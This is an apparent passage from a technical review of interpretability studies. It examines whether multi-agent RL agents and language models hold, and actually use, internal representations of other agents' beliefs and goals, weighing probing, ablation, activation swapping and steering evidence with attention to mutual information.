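In the studies above, any information about the other agent arose as a by-product of learning the game. Other researchers train networks specifically to encode it. A high score in such a network shows that this training worked, but not that agents would learn to encode others without it.

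In *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Oguntola, Campbell and colleagues (2023) chose in advance a layer of units to encode each agent's beliefs about the environment, such as which of two landmarks is the target. They provide the correct answers for these units during training. The other units at that stage of the network form a "residual", which carries whatever else the agent needs. Training minimises an estimate of the mutual information between the belief units and the residual, to prevent the agent from storing its beliefs in the residual and ignoring the belief units.

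The agents also receive a reward for accurately predicting one another's belief units. The researchers tested this in a game where two agents try to get close to a target landmark while keeping an adversary unsure which of two landmarks it is. No agent knows the target at the start. The two agents observe a weighted sum of their distances to it, while the adversary must infer the target from their behaviour. When the two agents received the prediction reward, their average score rose from 2.21 to 2.76 and the adversary's fell from −15.17 to −17.78. When only the adversary received it, its score rose to −14.01. The experiment covers one simple game with five random seeds, and the researchers call the results preliminary.

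This design makes it much easier to locate a belief, because the researchers know which units should hold it. When one agent predicts another's belief, they can also read the true value of the target variable from the other agent's belief units. However, the separation depends on how accurate the estimate of mutual information is. If the estimate misses some relationship between the two groups of units, the residual can still contain information about the beliefs.

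*Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues, 2026) leaves more of the choice to training. It uses four encoders, small recurrent networks that read the agent's own observations and previous actions. The first learns to predict the opponent's next action, the second what the opponent observes, the third the future state of the game, and the fourth the agent's own future rewards. A learned weighting combines their outputs into an input for the network that chooses actions. The rewards encoder is trained with InfoNCE, the neural lower bound described earlier, which is used here to increase mutual information rather than to measure it.

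The researchers tested whether the rewards encoder's output identified which opponent the agent was facing, even though the encoder was not trained to predict the opponent. They trained a linear classifier on 1,600 episodes and tested it on another 400, in a simplified form of poker, a predator-prey game and a food-gathering game. The classifier did well above chance in all three. It also did better than a classifier trained on the output of an untrained encoder with the same architecture.

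The poker study used an untrained encoder as a baseline, which the landmark and Overcooked studies lack. The classifier performed near chance on the untrained encoder, so nearly all the information it could recover from the trained one came from training. However, the agent had trained against all the opponents in these tests, so the result may not extend to new opponents.

### Scores for single units

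In *Shared Spatial Memory Through Predictive Coding*, Fang, Guo and colleagues (2025) come closer to locating the information. Their agents explore a maze together and exchange short messages to find a hidden target. Part of each agent's network takes in the agent's own state and its partner's, and learns to predict what will happen to both. The researchers calculated the mutual information of individual hidden units with the agent's own position and with its partner's.

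Plotting one score against the other showed clusters of specialised units. Some units had high scores for the agent's own position and others for the partner's. Fang and colleagues compare the latter to "social place cells", neurons in the mammalian hippocampus that respond to where another animal is. Other units responded to a combination of both positions, and some to a particular distance between the two agents.

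The researchers then disabled 20 of the distance units. The network was worse at predicting the distance between the agents than when they disabled randomly chosen units. This is good evidence that these 20 units contribute to the prediction.

The network's training explicitly rewards accurate predictions about the partner, so we would expect the network to hold some information about the partner's position. Fang and colleagues describe the specialised units as emerging from training, but this applies only to how the network divides that information among its units.

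The partner's state is also an input to this part of the network, so a unit could have high mutual information with the partner's position just by passing that input along. The mutual information between each unit and the partner's next position, conditional on the partner's current position, would better indicate which units help predict the partner's movements.

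## Do language models have units that encode what others believe?

Language models hold information about what the characters in a story believe, and several studies have traced it to particular attention heads and directions in activation space. However, these components seem to serve more general functions, such as signalling that some record is out of date. Researchers have not shown that any of them is specific to beliefs.

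When the network is a language model, the model is the observing agent and the other agent is usually a character in a text. The experimenter writes the story and so knows exactly what the character believes, but can change the belief only by changing the words. The model's activations depend entirely on its text, so conditioning on the whole text would reduce every score to zero, just as conditioning on an agent's full sensor history does. Researchers instead have to design stories in which no single feature of the wording reveals the belief.

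In language models, a "unit" can be an attention head, one coordinate of a layer's activations, a direction that combines many coordinates, or even a weight. The studies below measured probe accuracy, selectivity (here, whether a unit's activity differs between two kinds of story), or the effect of an intervention on the model's answers. None of them computed mutual information between a unit and a belief.

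### Attention heads and a barista's false belief

In one story from *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024), a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. The researchers added a statement to each version, saying either that the pitcher contains oat milk or that it contains almond milk, and ran the text through Mistral-7B-Instruct. For each attention head, they trained one linear probe to predict whether the statement was true and another to predict whether Noor believed it.

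This design separates Noor's belief from the state of the world. If the four combinations are equally common, Noor believes half of the true statements and half of the false ones, so truth has zero mutual information with her belief. Whether she saw the swap also has zero mutual information with her belief. Only the two together determine what she believes, as in the exclusive-or examples. A linear probe can't combine two separate signals in this way, so if it succeeds on a head, that head must already encode the combination in a form the probe can read.

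Probes on many heads accurately predicted the truth. Probes for Noor's belief performed at chance on most heads but exceeded 80% accuracy on a group in the middle layers. By Fano's inequality, 80% accuracy on a balanced yes-or-no label implies at least 0.28 bits of mutual information between the head's activations and the label.

Mistral's own answers were much worse. It answered 95% of questions correctly when the character's belief was true, but only 33% when it was false. Zhu and colleagues then pushed the best heads' activations in the direction that their probes associated with "the character believes this, but it is false". This raised accuracy on false beliefs to 66% but lowered accuracy on true beliefs to 85%. The share of scenarios in which the model got both versions right rose from 31% to 58%. Pushing the activations in random directions had almost no effect.

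Results from a second model, DeepSeek-7B, show why the last of these figures matters. The same kind of intervention raised its accuracy on false beliefs from 47% to 74%, but raised the share of scenarios where it answered both versions correctly only from 37% to 38%. The intervention seems mostly to have moved the model's answers towards the out-of-date location, whether or not the character had seen the change.

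According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), later probing work found that representations of others' beliefs improve with model size and instruction tuning, but change with irrelevant variations in the prompt. Representations of the true state of affairs were more stable.

### A belief held as a position in the story

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) used interventions to work out how Llama-3-70B-Instruct answers questions about what characters in a story believe. In their stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, Carla then fills a cup with coffee, and the model is asked what Carla believes the cup contains.

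The researchers ran the model on this story and on a second one with new drinks and the characters in reverse order, so that the correct answer, "tea", was also the first drink mentioned. They copied the activations at the last token of the second story into the same position in the first, one layer at a time. The answer changed from "coffee" to "tea" when they copied a layer beyond 56, so those activations contained the drink itself. It changed to "beer", which is wrong for both stories, when they copied a layer between 34 and 52. Those activations must have contained something like "the drink mentioned first", which is beer in the original story.

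Prakash and colleagues call this process a lookback. The model marks each character, object and drink as first or second, and stores the marks for the character and object together with the drink's mark. To answer the question, the model uses the character and object to retrieve the drink's mark, and only later uses that mark to retrieve the word for the drink.

Suppose the stories use two drinks and randomise which comes first. A unit that holds only the position mark has zero mutual information with the drink Carla believes is in the cup, but 1 bit with that drink's position in the story. Conditioning on the order of the drinks raises its mutual information with the drink to 1 bit. Sentence position is part of the code here, so conditioning on the answer's position, which is usually a confound to remove, would remove a real encoding of the belief.

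The model needs a further step when one character can watch the other. The researchers took stories in which Carla could not see what Bob did and the correct answer to a question about her belief was "unknown". They then copied in activations from stories in which she could see what he did. Copying the activations for the sentence about visibility changed the answer up to layer 23, and copying those for the question changed it after layer 31. Between these layers, the two replacements had an effect only in combination, like the exclusive-or pair.

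Each experiment used 80 stories that the model had answered correctly, so the results show how the model succeeds but don't measure how often it does. Because the stories had only two characters, the researchers couldn't tell exactly what information the visibility step retrieves.

### Separate places for the value and the point of view

In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) used even simpler texts, such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They searched for small sets of directions whose activations would change the model's answer when copied from another text.

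One such set, which the researchers call the value slot, contains the colour but no usable tag for whose colour it is. In models from three families (Qwen, Mistral and OLMo), directions they trained to control answers about Anna's belief had 87–95% as much control over answers about reality.

A different set of directions at the end of the question determines whether the model answers with Anna's colour or the real one. When the researchers copied this "router" from a text about another object in another colour, the answer always switched to Anna's colour or back to the real one, never to the colour in the other text. Removing the belief router from OLMo-2-7B lowered accuracy on questions about beliefs from 96% to zero.

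However, a probe that Steele and colleagues trained on the activations at the colour words distinguished believed colours from real ones with 100% accuracy in every layer from 1 to 28 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. If both kinds are equally common, that accuracy corresponds to one full bit of mutual information. But perfect accuracy from the first layer suggests that the probe was detecting traces of nearby words such as "believes". A ranking by mutual information would put units at the colour words near the top, even though the value slot there doesn't determine whose view the answer reflects.

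### The same heads respond to photographs and code

If a component encodes beliefs specifically, it shouldn't respond in the same way to an old photograph. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, tested this in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with three kinds of text:

- Alice sees a food truck on one street, and it moves after she has gone.
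- A photographer takes a picture of the truck, and it then moves.
- A Python program stores a copy of a list, and the original list then changes.

Each kind had a counterpart without a mismatch. In these versions, Alice watches the truck move, the photographer takes the picture afterwards, or the program gives the same list a second name instead of copying it, so both names show the change.

The researchers replaced the output of one attention head at a time with its output on a matched text, and measured how far the model's preference between the two possible answers shifted. Heads in layers 29 to 35 had the largest effect when the texts differed in whether the belief was out of date, and heads in layers 36 to 46 when the texts differed in the answer itself. When both differed, the sum of each head's effects in the first two cases correlated at 0.98 with its measured effect, across all 1,920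 heads. Gemma-2-27B showed a similar pattern.

The heads that respond to an out-of-date belief also responded to out-of-date photographs and copied lists in code. Their profiles of effects correlated at 0.76 between beliefs and photographs and at 0.90 between beliefs and code. The researchers then used the belief stories to select 22 of these heads and pushed their activations in directions estimated from each kind of text. On belief questions, the direction from photographs had 111% of the effect of the direction from beliefs, and the direction from code had 75%. Transfer from beliefs to code was weaker. On code questions, the direction from beliefs had 36% of the effect of the direction from code.

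These heads are like the unit in the earlier food example that records whether the other agent is mistaken, so a researcher who looked only for units with high scores for the belief's content could miss them.

Sahin and colleagues conclude that the model solves these tasks with general-purpose parts. They also note that not finding a belief-specific circuit doesn't prove that none exists. They looked for heads with an effect at the last token, so they could have missed a mechanism that acts earlier in the story.

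### A thousandth of a percent of the weights

In *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) looked for weights that theory-of-mind performance depends on. They used Fisher information, which here estimates how much a model's errors would increase if a weight changed slightly. They selected the weights that mattered most for theory-of-mind tasks, excluded those that also mattered most for ordinary text, and replaced the remaining selected weights with an average value.

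Changing as little as 0.001% of the weights, when those weights were selected rather than random, substantially lowered scores on theory-of-mind tasks in models such as Llama and Qwen but made ordinary text prediction only slightly worse. Changing random weights did not substantially lower the theory-of-mind scores.

Fisher information is different from the mutual information between a unit and a belief. These weights are the same in every story, so they have zero entropy and therefore zero mutual information with any character's belief. (The networks of Arnold and colleagues differed because their connection strengths changed during an agent's life.) The experiment measures how an intervention affects performance and doesn't locate information about a particular character.

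The damage made the models worse not only at theory of mind but also at repeating a sequence of words and, in most cases, at a broad test of knowledge. Wu and colleagues traced this to the mechanism that encodes word positions. They found no comparably damaging set of weights in models that encode positions differently, and one of these, Jamba-1.5-Mini, improved.

In a summary from Stevens Institute of Technology, one of the researchers says that models use their tracking of word positions to form internal "beliefs" and make social inferences. This dependence on positions is plausible and fits the lookback results. But a model that loses track of word order should fail many tasks that require following a story, so the experiment is weak evidence that some weights are devoted to social reasoning.

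### Human neurons and artificial ones

In the human recordings by Jamali and colleagues, described earlier, 49 of 212 neurons distinguished false beliefs from true ones. At the threshold they used, about five would have passed by chance. The neurons' activity identified false beliefs with 72% accuracy on trials that the participants answered correctly, but only 56% on trials that they got wrong.

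Members of the same group applied a similar analysis to language models in *Unveiling theory of mind in large language models* (Jamali, Williams and Cai, 2023). They tested versions of Falcon, LLaMa, Pythia and GPT-2 on 76 stories, arranged in pairs so that one story involved a true belief and the other a false one. They treated each coordinate of a layer's activations as an artificial neuron, averaged it over the words of the question, and tested whether this average differed between true-belief and false-belief stories. The question was identical within each pair, so any difference had to come from the story before it.

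For each model, the researchers report the layer where the largest share of coordinates passed the test. That share averaged 3.9% in models with at least 12 billion parameters and 0.6% in smaller models, and was highest in Falcon-40b, at 6.3%. The researchers describe a striking resemblance to the human neurons, but they used a threshold of 0.05 and report no correction for the number of tests. At that threshold, a properly calibrated test would pass 5% of unrelated coordinates, and choosing the layer with the most passes would raise that figure.

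The true chance rate was probably lower, because the two stories in a pair share most of their wording and a test that treats them as independent is too strict. Consistent with this, no coordinate passed in Falcon-40b up to layer 8, and very few passed in LLaMa-30b up to layer 9. Randomly swapping the "true" and "false" labels within pairs would show how many coordinates should pass by chance.

The decoding results are stronger. A probe that read a whole layer identified the type of story in pairs it had not trained on, with accuracy averaging 75% across the larger models and reaching 81% in Falcon-40b. If the two types are equally common, these accuracies imply at least 0.19 and 0.30 bits of mutual information, compared with 0.24 bits for the human neurons.

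The link to performance is weaker in the models than in the human data. Selective coordinates differed more between true and false beliefs on trials that the probe classified correctly, which the researchers take as evidence that these coordinates predict the model's performance. But this comparison sorts trials by the probe's accuracy rather than the model's. Models with more selective coordinates did answer more false-belief questions correctly, but they were also larger, and larger models do better on most tasks.

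Researchers can tell from the internal activity of both people and language models whether a character's belief is true. Any system that correctly answers questions about whether a belief is true must hold that information somewhere, so finding it in both is not evidence that they work in the same way.

Similar responses to new cases would be stronger evidence that the two systems are alike, but they appear to differ on photographs. Only 11 of the 49 human neurons also distinguished outdated physical records, such as old photographs, from current ones, whereas in Qwen, photographs and beliefs engaged many of the same heads. The comparison is imperfect because the human study recorded activity while the Qwen study changed it. The human recordings also covered only a tiny part of one brain region, and other parts of the brain may well respond to outdated records of every kind.

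### Controls for wording, position and truth

A unit that seems to encode a belief may respond to a simpler feature of the text. Researchers have tested several such explanations:

| What the unit or model might track | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which words the story contains | Jamali and colleagues (2023) shuffled the words of each story | Average decoding accuracy was 55%, near chance |
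| The last colour mentioned | Steele and colleagues randomised the order of events | Accuracy in Qwen2.5-3B differed by 28 points between orders, but three 7B models did well in either order |
| The only colour mentioned | Steele and colleagues added a second colour | A 3B model's accuracy fell from 94% to 28% |
| The verb "believes" | Steele and colleagues used "reckons" and "is convinced" | The router still worked |
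| The position of the answer | Sahin and colleagues varied it separately in Python programs | Activity in the heads followed whether the list was a copy, not the position |

Shuffling the words is the weakest of these controls. It rules out a unit that responds only to words such as "unaware", but it also removes the story's events, so it can't rule out a unit that tracks those events. In one pair of stories from the 2023 study, Charles leaves his wallet on a counter. The wallet falls to the floor in the false-belief version, and nobody touches it in the true-belief version. A unit that tracks whether the wallet moved would distinguish the two without encoding anything about Charles. The human study had a control for this explanation, but the language-model study reports none.

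The position control is also incomplete. In the belief and photograph stories of Sahin and colleagues, an out-of-date record always points to the location mentioned first. Only the programs separate being out of date from being mentioned first, so the evidence for beliefs depends on the heads working the same way in the stories as in the programs.

Steele and colleagues also changed what the characters could see. When a text said that Carol saw Anna paint a cup but didn't see Ben repaint it, swapping the painters' names in that clause changed the models' answer about Carol's belief in about 99% of cases. When the text stated a belief outright, adding a clause about who saw what left the answer unchanged in at least 95% of cases, so the answers did not simply depend on the word "saw".

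A model could still pass most of these tests with a rule such as "if the character missed the change, give the old value". That rule is correct for simple stories, and may be all that tracking a belief requires in them. It would fail when a character returns, hears a false report or learns of the change from someone else. Sahin and colleagues have not tested the attention heads they identified on such stories. They cite a 2025 test with more varied events, chosen to be difficult, on which GPT-4o scored 9% and Llama-3.1-70B scored zero. Both models are old, but Prakash and colleagues found lookbacks in a close relative of Llama-3.1-70B, so an orderly mechanism for simple stories may not extend to harder ones.

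### Conversations with users and other models

When a model talks to a real user, the text no longer determines what the other agent believes. The user may believe something they never mention, and asking about that belief may change it.

*CoSToM* (2026) takes a step from stories towards conversation, with a method for finding which layers hold the beliefs, desires and intentions of the speakers in a dialogue. The method involves running the dialogue through a model, inserting one layer's activations into a decoder and asking the decoder a question, such as what one speaker believes. Correct answers show that the layer contains enough information to work out the belief. But the decoder, like a powerful probe, may work out the belief itself from a layer that holds only a record of what the speakers said.

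The randomised private variable described earlier would also work for live conversations. An experimenter could tell each user one of two facts at random, keep it from the model, and test whether the model's activations come to predict which fact the user was told. This is easier with two language models, because the experimenter can put the fact in one model's prompt and record the other's activations. Sahin and colleagues suggest a related test of whether the heads they identified matter when models interact. It uses Decrypto, a communication game in which players have to consider what their teammates and opponents know.

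## Does the network use the information, and does that make it knowledge?

A hidden unit can carry information about another agent without affecting what the observing agent does. Mutual information is calculated from the unit's activation and the other agent's state, without considering the unit's outgoing connections. If those connections all have a weight of zero, the unit can still have one bit of mutual information with a partner's goal, but it has no effect on the action. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, likewise notes that later layers may never use a property that a probe can decode.

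A well-trained network can easily carry information it doesn't use. A recurrent network that keeps a general record of recent events will hold some facts it never uses, and it may use others only in situations that the recording didn't include. To find out whether a network uses the information a unit carries, a researcher has to change the activations and see whether behaviour changes.

### Removing a unit

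Removing a unit means replacing its activation with a value that doesn't depend on the input, and the choice of value can affect the result. Suppose a unit's activation is always 1, and the rest of the network uses it as a fixed offset. The unit has zero entropy, so it carries no information, but setting it to 0 could change every action, while setting it to its average would change nothing.

Hintze and Adami discuss this problem and choose zero as the closest equivalent to deleting the unit. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues also used zero in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), because setting units to their averages did more damage in their image classifiers. The choice may matter less in language models. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared the two methods on sets of neurons and found that the resulting drops in accuracy correlated at 0.80 to 0.98.

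Removing a unit can leave behaviour unchanged if another unit carries the same information. Suppose the observing agent chooses its door by the sign of the sum of two units, both +1 when the partner is heading left and −1 when it is heading right. Removing one unit changes the sum from ±2 to ±1 but keeps its sign, so the agent's behaviour changes only when both are removed.

The effect of removing a single neuron can also be too small to measure. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, removed neurons from a reasoning model with 250,880 neurons of the kind studied, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting its own written reasoning. The median effect of removing one neuron was about a quarter of the smallest effect distinguishable from rounding error. Rankings of single neurons from two halves of the data had a correlation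 of only 0.06, but for groups of 100 neurons the correlation was 0.78.

The effects of removing neurons one at a time also didn't add up to the effect of removing them together. In 45 of 50 groups, removing the whole group made the predictions worse, even though the separate effects summed to an improvement. So in a network of this size, finding no effect from removing one neuron is very weak evidence that the neuron is unused.

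A removal can also look harmless because the researcher measures the wrong behaviour. Mishra scored attention heads by how much their removal affected the model's final answer. These scores were nearly useless because the model had already stated the answer in its reasoning and only had to repeat it. Pruning heads by these scores left accuracy 27.6 percentage points lower than pruning by scores based on the reasoning. An agent's total reward may be similarly insensitive to removals, so it seems better to test them on episodes where the best action depends on the partner's goal.

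### Swapping activations between episodes

Suppose two episodes are identical except that the partner is heading left in one and right in the other. A researcher can copy a unit's activation from the first episode into the second at the same time step. If the observing agent then acts as though its partner were heading left, the activation has the effect that a signal about the partner's goal should have. Copying also gives the unit a value that the network produces on its own, which setting the activation to zero doesn't always do.

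However, a swap transfers every difference between the two episodes that the unit encodes. If the partner has already moved further left in one episode, the unit may encode the partner's position rather than its goal.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared swaps with linear probes in a network trained to count objects in simple images. The network has a set of activations, called a token, for each patch of the image, and a summary token that it uses to produce its answer. In the final layers, probes could read the total count from an object's token with over 90% accuracy, but swapping that token had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, probes did much worse on the object tokens, but copying an object token from a two-object image into a one-object image changed the answer from one to two.

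The summary token held the count by the middle layers, with probe accuracy above 90%, but swapping it changed the answer only in the final layers. Huang and Chang suggest that in the middle layers the network is still writing to the summary token, which would weaken the effect of a swap. By the final layers, the network no longer seems to move information out of the object tokens, so the count stored in those tokens has no effect. They call this account preliminary.

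If it is right, a failed swap doesn't show that the information is useless, because the network may overwrite the swapped value. An agent that sees its partner at every step could likewise correct a swapped-in goal at the next step.

### Adding a probe's direction

A linear probe gives each unit a weight, and these weights define a direction in activation space. A researcher can push the activations $h$ along the direction $w$ for "partner heading left":

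$$h' = h + \alpha w$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. If the agent then behaves as though its partner were heading left, the network probably uses something close to that direction. But the direction that best predicts a goal may differ from the one the rest of the network responds to.

Suppose the partner's goal $g$ is +1 for left and −1 for right, and $n$ is unrelated noise of +0.25 or −0.25. Unit 1 holds $g + n$ and unit 2 holds $n$. A linear probe that recovers $g$ exactly has to subtract unit 2 from unit 1. The agent responds to the sum of the two units, $g + 2n$, which always has the same sign as $g$, so it responds correctly to the goal in every episode. Adding the probe's direction to the activations raises unit 1 and lowers unit 2 by the same amount. This leaves the sum unchanged, so it has no effect on the agent's behavior at any strength.

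Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a similar mismatch in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They broke down the direction of a probe for whether a statement is true into sparse autoencoder features. Only about 12% of the features most aligned with the probe were also among the features the model's answer was most sensitive to. Removing features that were in both groups flipped the model's true-or-false answer for 13–27% of statements, compared with 6% for features aligned only with the probe and 1% for random ones.

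Part of that gap arose because the researchers had chosen the shared features partly for their estimated effect on the answer. The gap was smaller when they chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other (12.2% against 8.5%). Still, features that closely matched the probe's direction often had little effect on the model.

Whether steering works also depends on the layer. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) studied whether language models act on what the sender of a message intends. Probes for the intent worked best at layer 24, but a direction computed there from the difference in average activations failed to steer the model. The weights of a logistic probe at layer 30 did steer it, and stronger steering had larger effects. A researcher who had tested only layer 24 could have wrongly concluded that the model doesn't use its information about intent.

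A failed push is therefore hard to interpret without a positive control, meaning a push that should work if the method works. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) included one at the point where the model outputs its answer. That push changed none of 400 answers, so the researchers declared the whole steering experiment uninterpretable.

Successful pushes also need a control, usually a push of the same size in a random direction, because a strong push in any direction can disrupt behaviour. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) studied a network that solves Sudoku puzzles and mazes. Removing the probes' directions had about as little effect as removing random ones, while interventions on the network's full state had much larger effects.

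### The three-corridor experiment

*Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?* (Cao, 2026) tests whether an agent uses information about its partner's goal. Two agents start at the bottom of a 9 × 7 grid, and each must reach a goal at the end of one of three corridors. Each agent knows its own goal but not its partner's, and both lose reward if they collide at the entrance to a corridor. The agents' recurrent network keeps 32 values for each square of the grid.

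Cao trained linear probes on one agent's hidden state to predict which corridor its partner would take, and scored them by macro F1, which averages over the three corridors and penalises both false alarms and misses. The score rose from 0.344 at the start of the episode, about what guessing would give, to 0.903 by step five. Accuracy at step four was 75.5%. If the corridors are equally likely, Fano's inequality implies that this accuracy requires at least 0.54 bits of mutual information.

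Some of that rise may only reflect the partner's position. After a few steps, the partner has moved towards its corridor, so an agent that tracks its position will also hold information about its destination. A probe trained on the observation alone would show how much of the score this explains.

Cao then took the probe's direction for a corridor, scaled it to match the size of the agent's hidden state, and added it to that state during an episode. This slightly changed the probabilities of the agent's next actions but didn't change its longer-term behaviour. Of the three corridors tested, only the right-hand one had a direction with a larger effect than a random direction, and that effect was 1.35 times as large. This is weak evidence that the agent uses the information.

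Cao thinks the most likely explanation is geometric. The probe finds the direction that best predicts the partner's corridor. But the hidden state passes through several nonlinear steps before it affects the action, and these steps may respond to other directions. The network may also spread the information across many dimensions, each only weakly related to the corridor.

Alternatively, the agent may have little use for the information. Its own goal already determines which corridor it should take, so its partner's choice matters mainly for avoiding a collision. The experiment doesn't distinguish this explanation from the geometric one. Swapping the whole hidden state between episodes with different partner goals would help, because it doesn't depend on finding the right direction.

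Both agents also ran on the same network weights. Cao calls this a massive confound, because the probe could be decoding an artefact of the shared weights rather than an inference from watching the partner. But the weights stay fixed during an episode and the partner's goal varies between episodes, so the weights alone can't reveal that goal. Shared weights can still make the partner unusually easy to read, since it moves exactly as the observing agent would in its place, so the result may not extend to partners with different habits.

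Cao also tried the method on agents that others had trained to play Overcooked. Adding the probe's direction for a dish lowered the team's score by 20 points. But those agents compress the whole kitchen into 64 numbers that don't correspond to particular squares, so Cao couldn't tell whether the change had altered the agent's representation of where the dish was, altered its representation of who was holding it, or just disrupted its play in general.

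### Why the same method worked in Sokoban

Cao adapted the method from *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025), where it did change the agent's behaviour. That agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which it pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8 × 8 grid. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each probe's possible outputs were up, down, left, right and never.

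The researchers built levels with a short route and a long route to the same end. The agent normally takes the short one. They added the direction for "never" to squares on the short route, and the direction for the appropriate move at the start of the long route. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. The results for the last of the network's three layers, on 200 levels of each type, were:

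| What the researchers redirected | Probe's directions | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own path | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| The path of a box | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Success rates for random directions varied widely for the agent's path, with a standard deviation of 38 percentage points, so one random direction is a poor control. In the first layer, the success rate for boxes was only 56.2%, against 31.5% for random directions. Overall, the results are still strong evidence that the agent uses what the probes decode. In the examples shown, the intervention also changed the rest of the decoded plan, so the agent seemed to replan around it.

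Several differences could explain why Cao's intervention failed. Bush and colleagues changed particular squares, and they repeated the "never" part at every step, so the network had less chance to overwrite it. Their probes also decoded the agent's own next moves, which are much closer to its output than a partner's destination is. The Sokoban agent has no partner, so the study shows that the method can work, but it doesn't show that agents use information about others.

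### Do high scores predict damage from removal?

If a unit's score indicated how much the network relied on it, removing high-scoring units should do the most damage. Morcos and colleagues tested this in image classifiers with a selectivity index, which compares a unit's average activation for its preferred class, $\mu_{\max}$, with its average for all other classes, $\mu_{-\max}$:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

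In a network trained on handwritten digits, a unit's selectivity had a rank correlation of only 0.095 with the damage caused by removing it. In a network trained on small photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. A unit's mutual information with the class was also generally a poor predictor of the damage.

Measuring overall accuracy may have missed some of the damage. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that removing a unit can reduce accuracy on particular classes while having little effect on overall accuracy. But *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) reports that even the damage to the worst-affected class correlated only weakly with selectivity (an absolute correlation of about 0.22).

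Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, found another reason for the poor predictions. Units in later layers tend to have higher mutual information with the class, but they also tend to be more redundant, so removing them does less damage. Invented numbers for four units show what follows:

| | Mutual information (bits) | Accuracy lost on removal (points) |
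|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, unit A | 0.1 | 8 |
| Layer 1, unit B | 0.2 | 10 |
| Layer 2, unit C | 0.6 | 1 |
| Layer 2, unit D | 0.7 | 3 |

Within each layer, the unit with the higher score matters more, but across all four, the high-scoring units matter less. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within groups disappears or reverses in the combined data.

To reduce the problem of redundancy, Amjad and colleagues removed progressively more units, in order of their scores. When they ranked units across the whole network, removing the lowest-scoring ones could do more damage than removing units at random. When they ranked each layer separately, removing high-scoring units generally did the most damage. This held for networks whose units output zero for negative inputs, but was less clear for some other designs. In one layer, 100 high-scoring units were enough for full accuracy,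 but they had to remove about 250 to stop the network from classifying at all.

A search for units that encode a partner's goal should therefore compare scores only within a layer. Even if the network uses a high-scoring unit, it might have learned the task without developing such a unit. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, trained image classifiers with a penalty on selective units. They cut average selectivity by a factor of 2.5 with no loss of accuracy, and almost to zero with a loss of about 2%. The networks must still have held information about the classes, but in combinations of units rather than in specialised ones.

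Other ways of choosing units do find important ones. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) selected 2,672 neurons in a small language model, about 7% of those examined, because they matched neurons in another model. Removing them hurt text prediction much more than removing the same number of other neurons from the same layers.

### Information that reaches the output

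The removal algorithm of Hintze and Adami, described earlier, comes closer to measuring use, because it counts only information that also reaches the network's output. Divide the hidden layer into a set $U_R$ and the remaining units $U_0$, and let $A$ be the output, such as the observing agent's action. The relay information is

$$I_R = I(T;A|U_0) - I(T;A|U_R,U_0)$$

If all information about the target passes through this layer, the second term is zero, because the output contains no further information about the target once we know the state of every hidden unit. The remaining term is the information in the action about the partner's goal that the other units don't account for. If a unit encodes the goal but the network's actions are unrelated to the goal, the unit has one bit of mutual information with the goal but no relay information.

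Hintze and Adami then checked the measure by removing sets of units from their digit-recognising networks. Larger sets carry more information, and removing them does more damage, so the researchers included set size in the analysis. Relay information explained at least 75% of the variation in damage in the network they had assembled from ten small ones, and at least 45% in the ordinary network, where the information is more spread out.

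Relay information is still calculated from recordings, so it can't distinguish two units that always have the same activation. Suppose one unit drives the action and another copies the first but has no outgoing connections. Both units carry the same information, so each has zero relay information on its own. Only removing them one at a time shows which unit the network uses.

### Is information enough for knowledge?

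Showing that a network holds information about another agent does not settle whether it knows anything about that agent. In a series of essays, the independent researcher Alex Flint asked how to tell, from physical facts alone, whether knowledge is accumulating in some part of a system. One motive was to find out what an AI system knows without relying on its own reports.

High mutual information seems insufficient as a definition of knowledge. Suppose a computer in a shipping container uses a camera to find an object and stores the object's location. Over many runs with the object in different places, the computer's memory has high mutual information with the location, whatever format it uses to store it. But light from the object also makes tiny changes to the surface of the computer's metal case. In principle, the case could then have as much mutual information with the object's location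 as the memory does, though few people would say that the case knows where the object is.

A second counterexample is a computer that uses an electron microscope to map its own circuits. It seems to gain knowledge about itself, but its mutual information with itself always equals its entropy and so doesn't increase. Flint concludes that accumulating information seems necessary for accumulating knowledge but not sufficient, because mutual information doesn't measure whether the information is useful or accessible.

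The second case is easier to answer. One can measure the mutual information between the computer's memory and the rest of its circuits, and this information increases as the map grows.

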